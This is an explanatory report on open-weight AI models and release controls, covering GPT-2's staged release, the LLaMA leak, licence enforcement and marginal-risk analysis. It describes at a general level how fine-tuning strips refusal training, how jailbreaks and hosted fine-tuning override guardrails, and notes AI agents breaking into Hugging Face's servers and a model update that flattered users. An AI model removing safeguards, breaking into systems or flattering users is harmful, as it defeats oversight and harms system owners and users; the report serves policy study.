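# Open-weight AI models and the limits of release controls

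## What publishing a model's weights changes

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers set during training. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release some of their strongest models this way, and Meta, OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models too. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers run by the developer or a partner, and users can only send it requests.

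According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, open weights let researchers study a strong model without paying to train it, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. They also let companies keep sensitive data on their own machines and let developers adapt models to languages that large firms neglect. But they allow malicious users to remove a model's safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that should stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Companies disagree about how to weigh the benefits against this risk. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive,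 Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

A developer cannot get a model's weights back once others have copies. A release control is a measure that limits who gets a model, when, or on what terms, and most of the familiar ones assume that the developer still holds the only copy.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values called weights through multiplication and addition, and uses the result to pick the next fragment of text, or token. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights contain what the model has learned, including grammar, chemistry and a tendency to refuse certain requests. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware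 can therefore run the model.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on a much smaller set of examples, to change how it behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts. Someone else might fine-tune it on examples of complying with requests it used to refuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and others in which ordinary, harmless datasets accidentally weakened it. Few users need to do this themselves, because people share the modified models. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, CBS News found more than 8,000 entries under "abliterated", slang for a model whose refusals someone has removed.

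### From hosted access to open source

Between a secret model and a fully public one there are several stopping places. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted five years of releases into six levels:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model, as with DeepMind's Gopher at the time.
- Gradual or staged: the developer widens access in steps and studies the effects in between.
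- Hosted: users type into an app or web page, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- API access: other companies' software sends requests to the model through a programming interface, and the developer may also offer fine-tuning there.
- Downloadable: users get the weights.
- Fully open: users get the weights along with the training data, the code and the documentation.

Staged release differs from the other options in this list because it describes a schedule rather than a level of access. A developer can move through several levels of access before publishing the weights, provided the weights don't leak first. Stability AI planned to do this in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

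The big step in releasing a model is going from API access to downloadable weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws a red line across the spectrum of release options at that point, because a developer who crosses it can no longer update filters, cut off a user or shut the system down.

Developers who publish a model's weights differ in what else they release, which causes confusion over the term "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To allow this, the developer must release the parameters (the weights and other settings), the complete code for training and running the system, and enough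 information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, provided they describe it fully.

Most models that people call open source fail this test. Meta released its Llama models without training code and under a licence with restrictions. An international group of researchers built BLOOM in the open and released its data and code, but its licence forbids certain uses, so it doesn't meet the requirement that people be free to use the system for any purpose. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the boundary between the terms as still unsettled, with leading developers writing their own "community" licences. The label makes little difference to misuse, because running a model or fine-tuning away its refusals requires the weights but not the training data. It matters more to researchers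 who want to reproduce the training, and to lawyers, because some laws regulate open-source models less strictly.

### Which controls survive

The table sets out the usual controls on a hosted model, followed by three that do not depend on a server.

| Control | How it works while the developer keeps the weights | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| User checks | The developer verifies who a customer is before granting access | Lost: anyone who has the file can pass it on |
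| Usage monitoring | The developer's servers log requests and flag patterns of abuse | Lost: the model runs on machines the developer cannot see |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers | Lost against anyone who wants them off; still useful to deployers who keep them on |
| Rate limits | The server caps how much each user can generate | Lost: only the user's own hardware sets a cap |
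| Patches | The developer changes the model once, for everybody | Weakened: the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it |
| Account bans | The developer shuts out a user who breaks the rules | Lost: running the model takes no account |
| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | Lost: the developer can delete only its own copy |
| Refusal training | The model learns to decline harmful requests | Weakened: it travels with the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it |
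| Gaps in knowledge | The developer filters hazardous text out of the training data | Largely kept, though a user can supply the missing text in a prompt |
| Licence terms | The developer forbids certain uses by contract | Kept on paper, hard to enforce |

The controls marked as lost all sit on the server, between the user and the model, so they don't apply to a person who runs the weights at home. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can release filters along with the weights, and that these can be very valuable but are trivial to switch off.

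Users sometimes have a good reason to switch off a model's safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze the attack. According to CBS News, the guardrails on advanced closed models wrongly flagged the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models. But closed models let developers act on misuse they detect. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could have supported biological weapons development, and it used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so only because the requests passed through its own systems, whereas the developer of a downloaded model would not have seen them.

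The clearest difference is that a developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and that users were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a better version and asked people to switch, but the faulty copies and every product built on them would have kept working.

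A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. This is a reason to wait when the risks are unclear, although waiting also delays everyone who would have used the model.

This comparison makes closed models look slightly more secure than they are. Users jailbreak them by finding wordings that get past the safeguards, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden the guardrails of hosted models through the fine-tuning that developers offer. Publishing the weights therefore removes controls that were already imperfect. When a safeguard fails on a hosted model, though, the developer can still see the jailbreak, patch it and ban the account.

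Engineers have looked for ways to release a model's weights while keeping control over its use. They have proposed running most layers on the user's machine and a few on the developer's server, tying the model to approved hardware, or encrypting it. Casper and colleagues find all of these methods immature. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and encryption that allows computation on encrypted data is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. A model that users cannot run on their own is also not open-weight in the ordinary sense, so these methods would serve mainly as a stage before publication.

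### Three moments at which a rule can act

A rule about AI models can act before release, at distribution or after release, and publication does not affect the three equally.

Before release, the developer has the only copy of the model and can test it, delay it, offer it to a small group or decide never to publish it. Publishing the weights doesn't weaken rules that apply at this stage, but it makes mistakes permanent and testing harder. Testers of a hosted model can examine the system as customers will use it, while testers of an open-weight model have to consider what it could do after a capable stranger has fine-tuned it. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe. Releasing a model in stages helps somewhat, because the developer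 learns from each stage while it can still withhold the weights. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese developer Z.ai, describe how the company gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and to API customers, and only then published the weights. This is the developer's own account.

Rules on distribution work through licences and the sites that host the files. Publishing a model's weights weakens both but does not make them useless. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that the licence for BigCode's open code-writing model requires anyone who shares the model or a modified version to pass on the same or similar restrictions. But Tse and colleagues report that restrictions often go missing when people upload derivatives, and Solaiman points out that an owner who cannot see how people use a model will struggle to enforce terms about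 use. Licences can still give a hosting site grounds to remove a model. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping, citing a section of the original project's licence. Removal deters casual users, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier, but a determined user can find another copy.

After a developer releases a model's weights, it loses most of its control over the model, and the main remaining control is the law's authority over whoever runs it. The law is easier to enforce against companies than against private individuals. A regulator can find and fine a company that builds a medical product on a published model. The company can also restore some of the lost controls by checking its users, keeping the filters on and banning abusers. Nobody has comparable control over a private person with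 a copy on a hard drive. Researchers are working on ways to identify a model from traces in its weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make today's watermarks undetectable. It is also unsettled who should be responsible for harm when a stranger has altered the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, and includes tools for tracing harmful models among its research priorities.

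### Hardware, skill and hosting

Not everyone can use a published model, because its weights have to fit into a computer's working memory. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has. Compressed versions need less, and small models run on a laptop, but Solaiman's remark that consumer hardware is unlikely to support large and powerful models still holds for the largest ones.

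People can use an open-weight model without its safeguards even if they lack the skill to remove them. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who run what they find; skilled developers with a single machine and public fine-tuning tools; professional teams; and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the model developer's. Fine-tuning the largest models takes a team, but once one team has removed the safeguards and uploaded the altered model, ordinary users can download it and need only know how to run it. They still need the hardware, so for the largest models the risk stays concentrated among well-funded users, as Tse and colleagues say, unless somebody offers the altered model as a service.

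Hosting is therefore the third limit, and the one that governments can most easily use. The Tech Policy Press opinion piece *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that users of a dangerous open-weight model would need a platform like Hugging Face or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban would bind all of these. This argument works well only for models too big to run at home. The piece also concedes that US law does not easily reach offshore facilities.

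### Training compute

The person who downloads a model skips the expensive part, which is training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into it, and a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters, the weights used to process any one token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Processing the token takes 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about 4 more. The estimate covers the main training run and leaves out experiments and abandoned attempts.

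DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

It has many more weights than that in total, but uses only a fraction of them on each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its 405 billion weights on every token. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and solving the formula for tokens gives about 15.6 trillion. The two models were trained on nearly the same amount of text, so the eleven-fold difference in compute comes almost entirely from the number of weights used per token.

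Anyone who downloads a model's weights avoids the compute needed to train it. Running a model takes only 2 of the 6 operations per weight and token that training takes, so a user of DeepSeek-V3 would have to process about 44 trillion tokens, three times the training text, before using as much compute as DeepSeek used for training. Fine-tuning the model on ten million tokens takes all 6 operations, but only about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP in total, less than a millionth of the original run.

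Lawmakers have adopted training compute as a threshold for extra duties. A developer can estimate it from the training plan, before any weights exist, and the figure stays the same however many copies later circulate. The level of the threshold matters because one set between the two figures above would cover Llama 3.1 405B but not DeepSeek-V3.

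## GPT-2 and LLaMA: two early attempts to control release

Keeping a model's weights private achieves little if outsiders can afford to train an equivalent. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, and two students built their own version about six months later. In 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA a week after Meta began taking requests for them. Meta then let almost anyone download the successor models and relied on a licence to prohibit certain uses.

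### GPT-2's release in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that it had trained to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 could sometimes continue for a page in fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that some passages described fires burning under water. OpenAI nevertheless withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a version about a twelfth of the size.

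OpenAI feared that people would use the full GPT-2 model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but the company worried that a language model would make it cheap.

OpenAI did not expect to be the only owner of such a model for long, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish it. It argued that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The plan to release larger versions step by step came only in May, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

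| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process and a template for sharing models with partners |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

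OpenAI originally listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and both these and the revised figures are still in use. In May it justified the second stage of the release partly by noting that many groups could already train a model of that size. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) reported the release of the full model in November.

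### What OpenAI studied between the stages

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI had four institutions study the larger GPT-2 models before releasing them to the public. Cornell University studied whether readers believe the models' text, the Middlebury Institute how extremists could use the models, the University of Oregon bias, and the University of Texas at Austin how to detect the models' output. Partners received the model under a legal agreement, used it through a secure interface, or did both.

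Under the agreement, partners could not pass the model to anyone else or use it commercially. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and hand over any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication on safety grounds. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that adding partners makes a hack or a leak more likely.

In early experiments by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the organisation Politiwatch, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article, and a person picked out the most readable results. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found such texts credible, compared with 83% for genuine articles from the newspaper. Because a person selected the texts, these results are better evidence about propaganda chosen by a human editor than about text generated without supervision.

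Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study without the editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

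OpenAI took the small gain from the 774-million-parameter model to the full model as a reason to publish the full one. But OpenAI had released the 774-million model itself, in August. Compared with the model from May, the full version gained 0.84 points, and Kreps and McCain did find that gap significant. A developer who releases a model in small enough increments can usually report that the next one adds little. The average also doesn't show the quality of the best outputs, which would matter to a propagandist. The full model got top marks on all three questions from 19 readers, compared with 14 for the next size down.

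The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources and mostly reproduced the intended ideology, although one right-wing model produced several lines against imperialism and Christianity. The team then ran the texts through the detector from Grover, a fake-news model built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In a small sample, the detector missed most of the text from the fine-tuned models. But it almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator would have grounds for suspicion.

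OpenAI also worked on detecting GPT-2's output. Its first detector, which looked only at words and pairs of words, correctly classified 88% of samples in tests with the smallest GPT-2 and 74% with the largest. Guessing would have scored 50%. By November a better detector had reached about 95% on the full model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% or more. To see why, suppose a website checks a million posts, of which GPT-2 wrote 10,000, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It catches 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so more than four in five flagged posts are false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

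Meanwhile, OpenAI watched forums that people had previously used to organise disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical understanding, but no working code and no clear cases of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had died down by mid-May. They acknowledged that watching forums reveals little about organised criminals or intelligence services, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

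### The replication at Brown University

In August 2019, when OpenAI had published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 but not the full model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both were master's students at Brown University, and neither had worked on language models before.

*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, explains how they replicated GPT-2. They took Grover's public code and changed its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had kept its dataset private but described it as web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so the students collected pages whose links had more than three upvotes. They removed duplicates, very short pages and Wikipedia, which would have contaminated the tests. They had to guess at some of the cleaning, and their attempts to get details from OpenAI's researchers failed.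 The finished model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google supplied it.

They gave two arguments for publishing. The first was that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to reproduce, and if two newcomers could reproduce it, many others could too. The second was that defenders needed large language models, which were the best available tool for recognising machine-written text.

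The first argument is partly right. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, includes the same lesson from the case, that an attacker with enough skill and computing power could have built GPT-2 before anyone had prepared for it. But the two graduate students who rebuilt it had skill and donated hardware that an ordinary spammer would lack. Once they had uploaded the weights, a spammer could use the model without the skill or the $50,000 needed to build it.

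OpenAI's later results weaken the second argument. Its 95% detector used RoBERTa, a model that cannot write text in the way GPT-2 does, and RoBERTa was consistently better at detection than a GPT-2 of similar size. A detector needs examples of the large model's writing to train on, but OpenAI had published a large collection of them in May without publishing the weights. With samples alone, however, defenders could not fine-tune the full model and test whether their detectors still worked, and the Middlebury team had found problems detecting text from fine-tuned models.

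Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a GPT-2 replica of the same size and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his explanation, he accepted that his model would have had less impact than OpenAI's, but he thought releasing it would undermine the point he wanted to make. The Brown release appears to have done no harm, and Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes how the chatbot boom brought new interest in the students' copy of the training data.

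### The charge of publicity

Many researchers thought OpenAI was calling GPT-2 dangerous to get publicity. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction among academics as largely negative. They saw nothing special in the model and no reason to withhold it except to attract the media. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. Mark Riedl, another AI researcher, pointed out that withholding the model made it look more impressive and also stopped anyone from checking. The Next Web quoted the researcher Matt Gardner, who complained that journalists had received early access to the results under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model.

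Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said they were not highly confident that people would use GPT-2 for good more often than for harm, VentureBeat reported. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended controlling the model's release as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them because none existed in AI.

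OpenAI probably wanted attention and was also concerned about misuse. The embargo is fair evidence that it wanted attention, but a lab that only wanted headlines had little reason to spend the next nine months negotiating with universities and then publish a report admitting that determined people could rebuild the model anyway. These motives don't show whether the delay was useful.

### Whether staging bought anything but delay

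In a blog post that Zeus News linked to, a machine-learning researcher argued that withholding GPT-2 would achieve nothing, because tens of equally strong labs could be expected to produce a similar result within a month or two. He was more or less right about their ability. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none of them had published a full-size model. OpenAI's delay held for six months mostly because other people went along with it. Leahy had held back, the Grover team released its own model in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a version no larger than what was already public.

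The staged release gave OpenAI's partners time, and they used it, but their work may not have required the full model to stay private. Kreps and McCain needed only texts, which OpenAI could have supplied either way. The stronger argument for waiting is that the results arrived while OpenAI could still decide not to publish. In August it said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plans. Its plans did not change, even though the Middlebury study had shown that GPT-2 could learn to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI never said in advance what finding would have stopped the release, so it is hard to tell whether any finding could have done so or whether OpenAI was simply following a schedule.

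The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that staging worked either. From August anyone could download the Brown model, which was about as good as the one OpenAI was withholding, and in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. The period was short and the method of observation was weak, but this suggests that the danger in 2019 was smaller than OpenAI had feared. By November other groups had also released larger models. OpenAI said it went through with the last stage mainly to give the community a complete example of a staged release.

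Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release did little for a model others could copy so easily, but that it set a precedent. That verdict still looks sensible, and developers continue to release models in stages in 2026. Solaiman, who led the OpenAI report, later wrote in her survey of release methods that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. But the precedent was flawed because OpenAI chose its own examiners and could delay their papers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not have to fear losing it after an unflattering result.

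Clark himself became more doubtful. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as writing that the harms people forecast for AI tend to arrive eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. Staging GPT-2's release could have gained only limited time in any case. By 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

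### LLaMA: a week of restricted access

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks in a comparison, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta published the code for running the models but gave out the weights only on application. Researchers at universities, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could apply, and had to accept a licence that ruled out commercial use.

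Outside researchers could therefore study the weights directly, but Meta was now handing complete copies to people it did not employ.

On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for the model, a user of the anonymous forum 4chan posted a torrent of it, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to delete. Others soon uploaded the weights to GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta asked for their removal. At two bytes per weight, the smallest LLaMA takes up 14 gigabytes and the largest 130, so a good home computer could run the smallest. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that 4chan users soon claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines, and called the leak the first public one of a major technology firm's proprietary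 AI model.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement that ZME Science reproduced, a spokesperson said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but that the company still believed its strategy balanced responsibility and openness.

The trade-off OpenAI's team had described in 2019, between the number of partners and the risk of a leak, explains much of what happened. If each recipient independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the chance that none of n recipients leaks them is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of no leak is 99.6% with four partners, the number OpenAI had, and about 37% with a thousand recipients. Better vetting lowers p, but any programme large enough to be useful to a whole research community depends on many people never making a mistake.

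On 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask about the leak. They thought Meta had hardly vetted anyone. According to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), published by Hawley's office, they wrote that the safeguards appeared to have been minimal and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". The weights had already been circulating for three months, so the senators could only press Meta to handle future releases differently.

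### Cheap derivatives

As Meta had trained it, LLaMA continued text, like GPT-2, and did not reliably follow instructions. In mid-March 2023, a team at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team trained it on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a hosted model. They estimated that the examples cost less than $500 and the fine-tuning less than $100. In a small comparison, Alpaca's answers were about as good as those of text-davinci-003.

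The Stanford team followed Meta's rules by barring commercial use, as the LLaMA licence required, and by publishing their data and code but not Alpaca's weights. They also closed their public demonstration after about a week because of the cost of running it and the false or harmful text it sometimes produced. These steps did not stop others from building similar models, since a hobbyist could do so for a few hundred dollars using the leaked LLaMA weights and the published data and code.

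Another academic group faced the same problem a few weeks later with Vicuna, a chatbot made from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. To respect Meta's licence, the group released only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's, which are useless without the original. If LLaMA had still been private, Meta's approval process would have controlled access to Vicuna as well. After the leak, anyone could download LLaMA's weights and add the differences to get Vicuna.

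### Llama 2 and control by licence

Meta stopped trying to keep its model weights secret when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Anyone who filled in a form and accepted the terms could download models of up to 70 billion parameters, including versions trained for conversation, and use them commercially. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to request a separate licence, a condition aimed at Meta's largest competitors. Meta also prohibited using Llama 2's output to improve other large language models, but relaxed this rule with Llama 3.1 in 2024.

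A separate use policy prohibited uses including violence, fraud, malware, child exploitation, military applications and espionage. Whether a model with such restrictions counts as open source under EU law is a separate question.

Companies have reason to obey these terms, since Meta can sue them and their customers may ask whether they have the right to use the model. Meta's licence for some later models that process images as well as text excluded companies based in the European Union, and a careful European company would respect that even though its engineers could easily find the files.

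To enforce the licence against someone who ignores it, Meta has to find out about the breach, identify who is responsible, and have some means of making them stop. It cannot monitor downloaded copies. If it learns of a breach in some other way, it can terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. If the user refuses, Meta would need a court to compel them, and the licence assigns such disputes to courts in California.

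### Llama and China's military

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool from an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of them worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. A paper they published that June described how they fine-tuned the model to collect and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions. They named the result ChatBIT.

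Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its use policy. This was plainly a correct reading of the terms, but it had no practical effect. The case came to light because the researchers had published their work, not through the licence. Reuters could name them and their institutions, but Meta had no way to make them stop, since a Californian court has no practical power over a research institute of the Chinese army.

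It is less clear that Llama helped the Chinese military much. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogues, which Meta's head of AI research called a drop in the ocean compared with the amount of text used in ordinary training. They did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. A spokesperson for Meta added that one outdated American model hardly mattered given what China was investing in AI. Even if the breach did little harm, that doesn't show that the licence could have prevented a more serious one.

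A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use that would let US defence and security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The Chinese researchers had used Llama without Meta's permission, whereas American arms manufacturers had needed it, or at least wanted it before they would build on Llama openly. The ban had thus mainly restrained American organisations, even though the US government was the one Meta was most willing to help.

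Delaying GPT-2's release could limit access only while everyone able to train a similar model chose not to publish one, and a single release by two students ended that control worldwide. LLaMA's application process depended on every recipient keeping the weights private, so a single upload to 4chan had the same effect. Llama 2's licence depends on each user's willingness to obey it. If one user breaks it, companies that fear a lawsuit still have to comply, but the licence offers very little protection against a government or a criminal willing to ignore it.

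## The marginal-risk test and the US report of 2024

How much it matters that a release control has failed depends on the harm that follows. If criminals can already choose among ten models that write convincing phishing emails, an eleventh changes little for their victims. Researchers and regulators therefore try to estimate the marginal risk of a release, which for any given kind of misuse is the difference between two quantities:

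marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A release can raise it by making attacks succeed more often, by making them more damaging, or by leading people to attempt attacks they otherwise wouldn't have. A release can also lower it if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do, in which case the marginal risk is negative. Every figure for marginal risk is an estimate, because a developer either publishes a model or doesn't, so nobody can observe expected harm both with and without the release.

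### Three possible baselines

Marginal risk is measured against the harm that would occur without the release, so it depends heavily on what that baseline includes. In a hypothetical example, one kind of fraud costs its victims $2 million a year when fraudsters have only search engines and ordinary software. Closed models with safeguards raise the losses to $2.3 million, the open-weight models already in circulation raise them to $2.7 million, and a new open-weight model would raise them to $2.8 million. The new model's marginal risk is $800,000 a year if the baseline includes only search engines and ordinary software, $500,000 if it also includes closed models, and $100,000 if it also includes the existing open-weight models.

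| Baseline | Losses at the baseline | Marginal risk | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $2.0 million | $0.8 million | What AI as a whole contributes |
| Closed models with safeguards | $2.3 million | $0.5 million | What open weights contribute, old and new |
| Existing open-weight models | $2.7 million | $0.1 million | What this one release contributes |

A supporter of the release can correctly calculate a figure of $100,000 and an opponent $800,000, because they compare the model with different alternatives. For a developer deciding today, the comparison with existing open-weight models is the most relevant, because the developer cannot withdraw those models. A legislature writing a rule for every developer has more reason to compare with closed models, since its rule would affect a series of future releases.

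The closed baseline matters because open-weight models usually follow closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite research that found them consistently 6 to 12 months behind. A new open-weight model therefore rarely does something that no model could do before. Most of the risk it adds over closed models comes from the lack of controls and the larger number of people who can alter it.

### The six steps

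Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. A foundation model is a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and by an open one they mean one with widely available weights. Most of them worked at universities, but they also included people from Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, companies that distribute or publish open models. They adapted their six steps from threat modelling, a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how:

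1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Existing defences can change the result a good deal. A language model may write better phishing emails than a human fraudster, but its emails still have to get past spam filters and the warnings in the victim's browser. If these defences work equally well against both, the model adds less risk than the quality of its writing suggests. The fifth step allows for defences that do not exist yet, including ones that defenders build with the same open models.

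Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left steps out or covered them only partly. The studies of spear-phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of marginal risk. A study can correctly find that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without testing whether the model gives more than a search engine does.

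When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps, they got opposite results for two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had long had free tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it crashes. Defenders could run the same tools on their own software first, and they had better access to it. Keeping a model closed would not have helped much, because a request to find bugs looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or the company's own engineer.

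That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. It also described the models of early 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had automated such searches with open models. AI systems have since become far better at attacking computers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The old judgement therefore cannot settle the question for current models.

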